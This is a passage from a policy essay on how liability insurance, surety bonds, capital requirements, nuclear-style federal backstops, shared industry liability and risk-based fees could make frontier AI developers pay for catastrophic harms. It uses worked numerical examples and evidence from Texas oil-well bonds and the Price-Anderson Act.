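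Outside auditors could also provide independent checks. CSIS recommends that governments license private organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, so that insurers have reliable information. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) sees a conflict of interest when developers choose their own auditors. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer risks its own capital on its judgment. That is an advantage, but cyber insurers also had money at stake and were still lenient with customers who could leave. A single insurer that developers could not leave would find it easier to be strict than either competing insurers or auditors chosen by developers.

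### How much cover?

An insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster depends on how much cover it provides. In the earlier example, a precaution worth $1.6 billion to society cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. If the precaution does this every year, the insurer's expected annual saving is only one ten-thousandth of the most it could have to pay.

| Limit of the policy | The insurer's expected saving each year |
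|---|---|
| $100 million | $10,000 |
| $2 billion | $200,000 |
| $20 billion | $2 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million |

The insurer is in much the same position as a judgment-proof firm, because it does not bear losses above the policy limit. If the premium on a $2 billion policy accurately reflected the risk, taking the precaution would lower it by only $200,000, which is far too little to influence a developer worth $1 trillion.

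One proposal would make the most ambitious AI developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The insurer could then lose up to fifty times Trout's $2 billion, but most of the range is above his $20 billion ceiling for private cover.

Trout thinks a high limit would be enough, because once a potential loss is large enough, insurers and developers would not do much more to prevent an even larger one. This is plausible where the same safeguards prevent both a $2 billion accident and a far worse one, but less plausible where only the larger loss could justify a very expensive precaution, such as delaying a release by six months.

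Under a mandate, an insurer would influence developers mainly through its right to refuse cover. A developer that would ignore a $200,000 discount would still have to take the insurer's demands seriously, because a refusal would stop its work. A joint underwriting association might insist on costly precautions even with only $2 billion at stake, because it would not pay for them. A mutual would probably be less strict, because its owners would have to pay for the precautions.

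### When should cover begin, and who should pay first?

A law could require developers to have insurance from the start of training or only from release. A rule that began at release would miss a system that escapes during testing, as in Trout's example, and would let a developer use a powerful system inside the company for months without insurance. But nobody can test a system before it is trained, so an insurer could at first judge only the developer's plans and record. It would make sense to require insurance from the start of training and let the insurer change its price and conditions after testing the finished system.

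The requirement could also depend on how people use AI. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain applications. Some of its authors work for an insurer, which would gain customers from such a rule. Insurers would find it easier to price a particular use, such as driving a taxi, than everything a general-purpose system might do. But the rule might not apply to a developer whose system a terrorist misuses, and the terrorist would be unlikely to have insurance or much money.

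It also matters whether the insurer pays first or, as Weil prefers, only after the developer's own assets are gone. Take a developer with $5 billion of assets and a $2 billion policy. In a $7 billion accident, the order makes no difference, since the insurer pays $2 billion and the developer loses everything. But in a $1 billion accident, the developer pays nothing if the insurer pays first and the full $1 billion if the insurer pays last.

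Insurance that covers only losses beyond what the developer can pay therefore preserves the developer's own reason to avoid smaller accidents. It should also be cheaper, because the insurer pays only in the worst cases. But victims might have to wait for a bankruptcy court to sell the developer's assets, and those assets could shrink. If they fell to $3 billion and the insurer still paid only for losses above $5 billion, nobody would cover the $2 billion in between.

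Someone mainly concerned about unpaid victims should probably agree with Weil. But insurance that paid out only after Alphabet had lost everything would almost never pay out, so the insurer would have little reason to inspect Alphabet's work. Trout wants outsiders to check even the richest developers, and insurers will do that only if they stand to lose money while the developer is still solvent.

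### What if nobody sells the cover?

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their coverage. Traverse Legal's *AI Insurance Requirements* describes two standard clauses that took effect on 1 January 2026, written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording. They let an insurer exclude claims connected with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from a business's general liability policy. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have also filed for or sought approval of broad exclusions, including in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Some of this wording would exclude any claim that arises from the use of AI.

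According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and many older policies that don't mention AI may still pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers explicitly cover some losses, exclude others and leave the rest unclear.

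Specialists, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's own employer, are moving into the gap. Some established insurers also sell AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI system that screens mortgage applications, after evaluating the system. But CSIS estimates that one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover from this market. Even the higher figure is 2.5 per cent of the $2 billion in Trout's narrow mandate.

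Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They expect the market to meet the need for AI cover as it has for earlier kinds of liability, especially if lawyers and insurers treat bodily injury and property damage separately from other harms. This seems likely for ordinary accidents, because insurers can learn from claims as they accumulate, but much less likely for catastrophes. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects that no one would sell cover much above $500 million.

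Price is not the main obstacle for the largest developers. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than half a per cent of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The industry also has enough money to insure itself. Five large developers could start a mutual insurer with $2 billion by putting in $400 million each. Small developers could not contribute nearly that much, but Trout's mandate would apply only to frontier developers, and he suggests that any smaller firms it included could carry less cover.

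If legislators passed the mandate before anyone was ready to sell the cover, developers would have to stop work or break the law. Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012 after the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload there. A similar rule might work less well for AI, because a developer could move its computers to a country without the requirement more easily than a tanker could avoid those ports.

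Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". Legislators could avoid this by requiring only what insurers already sell, but $50 million would be even less cover than the mandate he rejects. They could instead announce the $2 billion requirement early enough for developers to form a mutual before it took effect. The American nuclear industry already has both a mutual and an insurers' pool.

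A pool would still need a way to set its premiums. If regulators let it charge any premium, it could shut a developer down without refusing cover, by charging more than the developer could afford. If they kept the premium low to protect the developer, the insurers in the pool would be subsidising a danger they had never agreed to cover.

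## What would a bond do that insurance does not?

Compulsory insurance moves the cost of an accident from the firm to its insurer, so the firm may take less care if the insurer cannot see how careful it is. Bonds and minimum-capital rules leave the cost with the firm, up to the amount it can pay.

With a cash deposit, the firm hands money to a regulator or trustee and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. A minimum-capital rule lets the firm keep the money in the business, so long as its assets exceed its debts by a set amount. This is cheaper for the firm, because the money can pay for buildings and machines, but an explosion that destroys the neighbours' houses might destroy those too. With a surety bond, a guarantor (usually an insurance company) promises to pay. It charges the firm a yearly fee and, unlike a liability insurer, makes the firm repay whatever it pays out on a claim.

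### The firm with $40 million

The firm in the earlier example could do $100 million of harm, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The table shows, in millions of dollars, who would bear the loss under strict liability. The last column shows how much the precaution would save the firm, ignoring premiums and fees, if no insurer or guarantor could observe its care.

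| Arrangement | Firm and owners lose | Insurer or guarantor loses | Victims go unpaid | Precaution saves the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| Full insurance | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Surety bond for $100 million | 40 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Assets raised to $60 million | 60 | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| Assets raised to $100 million | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The firm would not become more careful if it deposited its existing $40 million, because it would lose that money in an accident anyway. The deposit would only stop the owners from paying the money out to themselves or pledging it to a lender. The precaution would be worthwhile for the firm only if the owners put another $20 million at risk. Even then, the firm would accept some projects that do more harm than good. For example, it would profit from a project that earned $7 million, because its own costs would be $6 million, even though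 the cost to society would be $8 million. The firm would make the right decision about every project only if it had $100 million at stake.

Locking up money is expensive. Suppose the owners could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere and the deposit earns 3 per cent. Each dollar deposited then costs them five cents a year, so the extra $20 million would cost $1 million a year, and the $60 million needed to reach $100 million would cost $3 million. A one-year project that earned $9 million and cost society $8 million would be worth doing, but the $60 million deposit would bring the firm's costs to $11 million, and it would drop the project. If the firm could buy full insurance from an insurer that observed its care, its costs would be $8 million and it would go ahead.

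A surety bond ties up less money and pays victims in full. The guarantor can recover only $40 million from the firm, so it stands to lose the other $60 million. If the guarantor can observe whether the firm takes the precaution, it charges $3 million with the precaution and $6 million without it, and the firm takes the precaution. If the guarantor cannot observe this, the firm skips the precaution, as it would with no cover.

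A bond's advantage over insurance is clearest for a richer firm. An uninsured firm with $70 million takes the precaution because that saves it an expected $3.5 million. Full insurance would remove the saving if the insurer could not observe the firm's care. With a surety bond, the firm would still have nearly $70 million to lose, so it would stay careful. Guarantors sometimes also demand collateral from outside the business, as Boomhower notes in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). If the owners of the $40 million firm pledged $20 million of their own, the precaution would be worth taking there too.

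### Minimum capital or compulsory insurance?

In his 2005 paper, Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that requires people to own a minimum amount before taking part in a dangerous activity. The rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, but it makes nobody richer or more careful, because he treats people's assets as fixed. It also keeps out some people whose activity is worth the risk, so the best minimum in his model is always lower than the possible harm.

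If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best minimum asset requirement, because it lets poorer people take part in the activity and gives them a reason to be careful. If insurers cannot observe care, either rule may be better, and Shavell gives an example of each.

In the example that favours insurance, taking care makes no difference. The activity has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, and each person would gain either $5,000 or $15,000 from it. Only those who would gain $15,000 should take part, because the expected harm is $10,000. Requiring participants to have at least $50,000 in assets achieves this among people who meet the requirement, because they expect to pay at least $5,000 in damages. But it shuts out poorer people who would gain $15,000. Compulsory insurance at a premium of $10,000 deters those who would gain $5,000 and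 admits anyone else who can afford the premium.

In the example that favours a minimum asset requirement, people own either $20,000 or $50,000, and a precaution costing $2,490 cuts the chance of harm from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. The precaution saves someone with $50,000 an expected $2,500, so a $50,000 minimum admits only people who will take it. An insurance requirement strict enough to deter the poorer group would force the richer group to buy cover too. After paying the premium, the richer group would have less than $46,340 left to lose, and the precaution would no longer be worth its cost to them.

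Firms can raise money, unlike the people in this model. Shavell says this justifies a higher minimum, because fewer worthwhile businesses would have to close. It also strengthens the case for full insurance where insurers can observe care, because firms can borrow against future profits to pay the premium. He also considers banning liability insurance, which might make cautious owners more careful because they could not pass any of the loss on to an insurer.

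Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model for precautions that reduce the size of the harm instead of its probability. They find that it can then be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity completely. This version fits some AI safety work better than Shavell's, such as the ability to shut a system down quickly, which limits the damage after something has gone wrong.

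### Oil and gas wells in Texas

The best evidence on bonds comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), which studied a bond requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. A well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Some firms closed without plugging their wells, leaving these "orphan" wells for the state to plug. During the 1990s, firms with a good record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most producers did. A law passed in June 2001 abolished that option.

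The bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or about $6,600 for an average well. Firms could instead post a single "blanket" bond of $25,000 to $250,000 for all their wells. Among firms with bonds, 97 per cent bought one from a guarantor instead of depositing their own assets. The guarantor's yearly fee was usually 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond, but it could exceed 10 to 15 per cent for a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record. Boomhower estimates that a firm with five wells might pay $330 a year if the guarantor trusted it and $2,475 if not.

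Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Similar firms therefore became subject to the rule at different times between March 2002 and February 2003, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month.

The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that the share of firms leaving the industry rose from about 10 to about 16 per cent a year. It rose by roughly ten percentage points in each of the two smallest fifths of firms and did not measurably rise in the largest fifth. In the 2015 version of the study, the firms that left had 42 per cent more rule violations per well than those that stayed and were more than twice as likely to face plugging costs above two years' revenue. Other operators took over about 88 per cent of their leases. Among the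 smallest four-fifths of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Departing firms orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs. The 2015 version attributes most of the fall in violations and blowouts to firms that stayed in business, so the rule did more than remove the worst firms.

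The findings on departures and output are strong because the timing of the rule was close to random. The environmental findings are weaker because they compare the years before and after the rule, and other things might have changed over that time. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51 per cent relative to Louisiana, and the fall in the share of departing firms that orphaned wells was almost the same as without the comparison.

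Michigan's fuel tanks allowed a comparison between two kinds of insurance, whereas most Texas producers went from no cover to some, so Texas is better evidence that requiring cover reduces harm. But nearly all the Texas producers used guarantors, so the study can't separate the effect of the guarantors' scrutiny from the effect of having to repay them. It also doesn't show how a cash deposit would have worked.

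The rules may have hurt some careful firms. Supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen them said that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price, according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization. But Boomhower found that only a small share of firms received very high quotes, so high bond prices probably explain few of the departures.

Perhaps the most useful lesson is that a bond can be far smaller than the possible harm if it secures a cheap duty that prevents the harm. Boomhower estimates, very roughly, that an orphan well does $120,000 of damage, mostly by polluting groundwater. The bond for an average well was about a twentieth of that, but it could still work because plugging a well costs only thousands of dollars and removes much of the danger.

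### When the bond is too small

Many bonds do not cover the cost of the duty they secure. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, judged that 84 per cent of the bonds it could link to federal oil and gas wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) cites the agency's finding that the average federal bond was $2,122 per well, against an estimated clean-up cost of $71,000. A firm that abandoned such a well would save almost $69,000 after losing its bond. The government set the minimum amounts in 1951 and 1960 and did not raise them until June 2024.

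Texas has the same problem despite its success in 2002. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. Blanket bonds probably contributed, because under the 2002 rules a firm with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 per well. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones.

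Firms can also transfer the duty to someone who will never perform it. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes research finding that large companies tend to pass their low-value wells to smaller, less profitable firms. Utah has responded by requiring larger bonds from companies with many low-producing or at-risk wells and limiting their use of blanket bonds, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

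American mining companies must restore the land they damage, but *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes how companies avoid, delay or abandon the work. Dozens of "zombie" mines have left land damaged in the mountains of Kentucky. Even a large bond may not prevent delay, because an owner who calls a mine or well temporarily idle can argue that the duty to clean it up has not yet begun.

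### A bond for an AI system

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) notes that supporters of bonds recommended them particularly for innovations with uncertain effects, but had made little effort to explore the limits of such schemes. The paper looks for lessons in labour economics, where a worker might post a bond and lose it for slacking. An employer who keeps the money has a reason to accuse the worker falsely, and many workers could not afford the bond. A regulator that kept forfeited bonds would have the same reason to make false accusations, and a small firm with a new technology would have the same trouble raising the money.

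Detailed proposals for AI developers to post deposits or surety bonds are hard to find. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) instead propose bonds modelled on catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money, earn interest on it and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. The loss falls on the investors, much as it would fall on an insurer, so the developer has a reason to be careful only if investors can recognise danger and demand higher interest for it. Papyshev and colleagues expect them to do so.

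A rule requiring developers to deposit their own money would have to set an amount. If each dollar deposited cost a developer five cents a year, a $20 billion deposit would cost $1 billion a year. Like the cash reserve in Trout's thought experiment, the deposit would hardly change the incentives of the richest developers, but it would keep the money safe for victims. A start-up worth $2 billion could not make the deposit, and a guarantor would risk at least $18 billion by backing it. Few guarantors would accept that risk, for the same reasons that few insurers would.

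A bond that secured particular duties could be much smaller. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping safety tests before a release, and an inspector would catch it half the time. A bond of just over $100 million would make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. The developer might also forfeit the bond for hiding an incident or failing to protect its model from thieves. But while Texas regulators knew that cement helps stop a well from leaking, nobody knows which tests would prevent an AI catastrophe, so a developer could perform every duty, get its money back and still cause one.

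The bond would also need a rule for when the developer forfeits it. Smith, in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, describes a bond that a firm forfeits if its activities lead to a specified harm within a set period. As under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but someone would still have to show whose system caused the harm. Forfeiture could instead depend on a missed test or an unreported incident, which would be easier to prove.

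An independent trustee could hold the money and pay it to victims, so that the regulator would gain nothing by declaring it forfeit. The trustee should not invest it in AI companies' shares, which could collapse after the same accident that the bond has to pay for.

It is harder to decide when to return an AI developer's bond. The owner of a well can reclaim the money after plugging it, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw the copies. Holding a $20 billion bond for ten years would cost $10 billion, and the model might still cause harm after the money was returned.

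Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that when an activity has no precedent, the only evidence about its effects comes from research done beforehand. A regulator could demand a large bond at first and return part of it whenever research ruled out a particular danger. Each $1 billion returned would save the developer $50 million a year, which would pay for a good deal of research. The developer would also have a reason to report only reassuring results, so outsiders would need to repeat the most important experiments before the trustee released any money.

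## Who could stand behind losses too large for any insurer?

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion of one developer's losses. Victims of a larger disaster would need a backer with more money, and the obvious candidates are the other developers and the government. The American nuclear industry already has an arrangement that involves both the other reactor operators and the government.

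### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Act makes a reactor's owner bear all liability to the public for an accident. If the accident releases a lot of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability.

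The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, give the current figures. Claims from an accident at one large reactor would be paid as follows.

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | The plant's private insurers |
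| The next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor |
| About $0.75 billion more | The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

The plant's own policy comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, and cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025. Owners pay nothing towards the industry's share until an accident does more than $500 million of harm. Every owner then owes the same amount per reactor, whoever was at fault. To protect owners from a sudden bill, the Act limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait almost seven years for the full sum.

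If losses exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify a source for the money. Ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so victims could not claim from their own insurers either.

The system's biggest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. They eventually paid about $71 million, half of the private cover then available. This is good evidence that the system can pay quickly after a modest accident, but no accident has ever required the industry to pay its share.

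### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Congressional Research Service reports that critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Libertarians who insist on compensation have a more fundamental objection, which is that once damages reach the cap, an owner owes nothing more even if it has the money. Any further losses are either left uncompensated or paid by taxpayers, who did no harm.

The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving a gap of more than $42 billion for victims or taxpayers to bear. If a plant had a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year (an invented figure), insurance for that gap would be worth about $420,000 a year. That is more than a quarter of what the average site pays for its private policy.

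Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation at little cost to the taxpayer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that the government has made a little money from the system. But that shows only that no very large accident has happened yet. A free guarantee is worth something to its holder even if nobody ever claims on it.

A government can require cover without capping liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists Germany and Japan among the countries where an operator's liability is unlimited. Germany requires nuclear power plants to have €2.5 billion of financial security, and Japan requires ¥120 billion, which is less than $1 billion. France caps liability at €700 million. Unlimited liability should suit libertarians better than a cap,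 because victims can claim everything the operator owns. But an operator can still owe more than it is able to pay, and the Japanese government had to step in after Fukushima.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Trout's 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues for copying much of the American system. It proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.

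For these events, the developer would face strict and exclusive liability. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a hospital that used its system. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, especially as AI systems act with less human supervision. Exclusive liability also helps insurers. If victims could sue the developer, the hospital and several suppliers, one accident could lead to claims on many policies, and insurers would offer less cover on each. The law would also cap the developer's liability and require it to insure.

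Rothbard would object that exclusive liability lets a careless hospital escape and makes the developer pay for the hospital's mistake. Trout and colleagues note that the developer can usually recover money from others who were at fault, which partly answers the objection. Victims would be paid first, and the companies could argue about blame afterwards.

Trout answers the complaint about caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so a cap above the firm's worth takes nothing from victims that they could have collected. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion causes $50 billion of harm. Under unlimited liability, its victims get at most $2 billion. If the law caps liability at $20 billion but makes the start-up insure for that amount, they get $20 billion.

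This works only if the cap is well above what any developer could pay, as Trout says it should be. He says that raising the cap beyond $200 billion would probably not make developers much more careful. That may have seemed high enough for a start-up in 2024, but Anthropic is now worth $1.4 trillion. In the earlier example, a precaution that cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 10,000 saved Anthropic $140 million in expected liability. With a $200 billion cap, it would save only $20 million. The cap would have to exceed $1.4 trillion to meet Trout's condition, and nobody could insure that much.

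Trout also argues that a cap above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, and that AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable. But developers should do less if their work is expected to do more harm than good. If the benefits to society outweigh the harm, an economist might accept the subsidy, but Nozick could not accept it on those grounds, given his side constraints.

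### A federal backstop in stages

In September 2026, Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS, proposed that Congress prepare a similar system for AI but not start with the federal guarantee. Developers and their insurers would cover the first part of a loss, the industry would share the next part, and federal money would be available only above that. Allen mentions private cover of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but he cares more about the order of payment than the amounts.

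Allen would begin with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine incidents in confidence, much as American pilots report near misses, but the law would require them to report severe incidents in areas such as healthcare. State insurance regulators would also work out which AI losses businesses cannot insure. Allen argues that until regulators know this, Congress can't tell whether it needs to provide a guarantee, or how large it should be.

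The law would also have to define in advance which disasters count, how large the losses must be and who decides. Allen bases this warning on the NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether its policies excluded the attack as an act of war. They did not settle the $1.4 billion dispute until 2024.

A federal guarantee can make AI developers less careful, and insurers less interested in selling their own cover, long before anyone claims on it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance created moral hazard. Allen therefore goes too far in telling optimists such as Sharkey and Abraham that if the market does meet the need for AI cover, nobody will ever use the guarantee and it will cost nothing.

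Their better argument for acting in advance is that the government already insures everyone against disaster. It cannot credibly promise to leave victims without help, as the federal aid after the West Fertilizer explosion suggests. If taxpayers will bear the largest losses anyway, the government can at least charge developers for the risk and set conditions beforehand.

Waiting could also be expensive. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans. Aircraft stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers reacted the same way. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario,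 not a forecast.

A libertarian might answer that one bad policy does not justify another, and that the state should stop promising to rescue people. That answer is consistent, but it leaves the victims uncompensated.

### Making rival developers share the bill

If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, Friedman wants the other frontier developers to cover the shortfall before taxpayers do. He takes the idea from the American associations through which insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Riskier developers would owe more, whereas Price-Anderson charges every nuclear reactor the same amount.

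Suppose there are five developers, A to E. A has $40 billion and causes $100 billion of harm, so its rivals must pay the other $60 billion. A could have cut the chance of the accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent with a $3 billion precaution. These odds are far too high for a real developer, but they match those used for the firm with $40 million. The last column shows how much each rival's expected bill would fall if A took the precaution.

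| Developer | Riskiness score | Share of the shortfall | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | $24 billion | $1.2 billion |
| C | 3 | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| D | 2 | $12 billion | $0.6 billion |
| E | 1 | $6 billion | $0.3 billion |

Without an offer from its rivals, A would skip the precaution, because it would spend $3 billion to save an expected $2 billion. The rivals would save $3 billion between them if A took the precaution, so they could offer A slightly more than $1 billion to take it, and everyone would be better off. B would gain even if it paid the whole $1 billion itself, though it would rather wait for C or D to contribute.

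*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer cuts corners because it can't trust the others not to. Sharing the bill gives each developer a reason to want the others to slow down and be careful, so Friedman expects them to watch one another. They might agree to common safety practices and outside audits, or share research on controlling AI systems. They might also form a mutual insurer that offered more cover to members with better safeguards. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another in this way, although they compete for clients.

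The rivals may want this but be unable to bring it about. They are in the position of a guarantor who has backed a $100 billion bond for A, except that a guarantor can charge for the risk or refuse to take it, and B can't do either. If A rejected every offer and kept its work secret, B would still owe $24 billion after an accident.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies can discipline one another. American operators inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But shared liability was only one of the pressures on these companies. They also depended on the public's trust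 in nuclear power and faced a constant threat of tougher regulation. Most of them served separate areas, so they had less to fear from sharing information than companies racing to build the same product.

### Collusion, careful developers and the size of the pool

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably be legal under American competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would be dangerous, because five developers allowed to agree to delay risky releases could also agree to keep prices high or to set safety standards that no new company could afford.

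They would also share an interest in defeating the victims' claims. B would owe $24 billion if a court held A liable for the full $100 billion, so it might be cheaper for B to help pay for A's lawyers than for A's precautions. Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on courts' willingness to hold developers liable. Strict liability would help because it leaves less to argue about in court.

The libertarian complaint is that developers would pay for wrongs they had not committed. E, the safest of the five, would lose $6 billion because of A's accident. Friedman's main answer is that safer developers would owe less, but his formula does not measure safety well. It would estimate risk from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. A large, careful developer would therefore owe more than a small, reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking. To reward care, the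 formula would need to include the results of inspections or safety tests.

He also suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that A would repay over time. This would suit libertarians better, since A would eventually pay for its own accident, but a bankrupt company may have no future income to repay the loans with.

Friedman's strongest point is that someone has to bear the shortfall, and at present the victims do. They had no part in the accident either, and unlike E they were not making money from the technology. Rothbard would still leave the loss with the victims, because E invaded nobody's body or property. A libertarian who did not want to force E to pay could make joining the scheme one way of meeting a cover requirement. Developers could then arrange enough cover of their own or agree by contract to share one another's losses.

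Sharing the bill might also make A less careful, but only if the others paid before A had lost everything. Under the rule in the example, A still loses its whole $40 billion, so its incentive does not change. Friedman worries that this rule could destroy a developer close to an important safety discovery, or let its staff and technology go to a less scrupulous rival, so he considers making the others pay once damages exceed a fixed sum. If that sum were $20 billion, the precaution would save A $1 billion instead of $2 billion. Letting officials decide case by case which developers to rescue would be worse, because the most important ones would expect a rescue.

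Even a common pool may be too small. Together, the largest developers could probably cover a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, which was about $125 billion. But if five developers could each raise $200 billion, their $1 trillion would be only a sixteenth of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. They might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money, because a disaster caused by one company's AI could make every other AI company's share price collapse. Friedman's scheme therefore looks most useful for losses between about $20 billion and a few hundred billion.

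### A fee for risks that nobody will cover

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government take over liability for AI disasters too large to insure, in return for fees that developers pay in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run. The nuclear programme once charged similar fees, but it based them on a plant's maximum power, so owners could not lower them by running a plant more safely.

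Trout wants the fee to reflect the danger. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts from universities, insurers, government and the developers themselves would estimate how likely it was, in regular surveys. They might be asked, for example, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power was to cause a particular disaster within ten years.

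Rewarding the experts for being right would mean waiting for a catastrophe, so Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 40 per cent of experts call a risk high, but the group had predicted that only 25 per cent would. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "high" scores log(0.40/0.25), or about +0.47, and "low" scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The method favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect "high" to be more common than the group predicts, so giving that answer offers the best chance of a reward.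 This holds only if the expert believes most of the others are honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because low estimates would reduce their fees. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its rivals' fees, and might even exaggerate their risks. Trout would therefore include far more independent experts than developers, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

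The method can reward experts for giving honest opinions, but the fee will still be wrong if most of them share the same mistake. For extinction, even a small error in the estimated probability changes the fee greatly. At the earlier figure of $80,000 trillion, a training run with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would owe $80 million, but at one in a million it would owe $80 billion. Experts disagree by many percentage points. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 per cent, but a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more.

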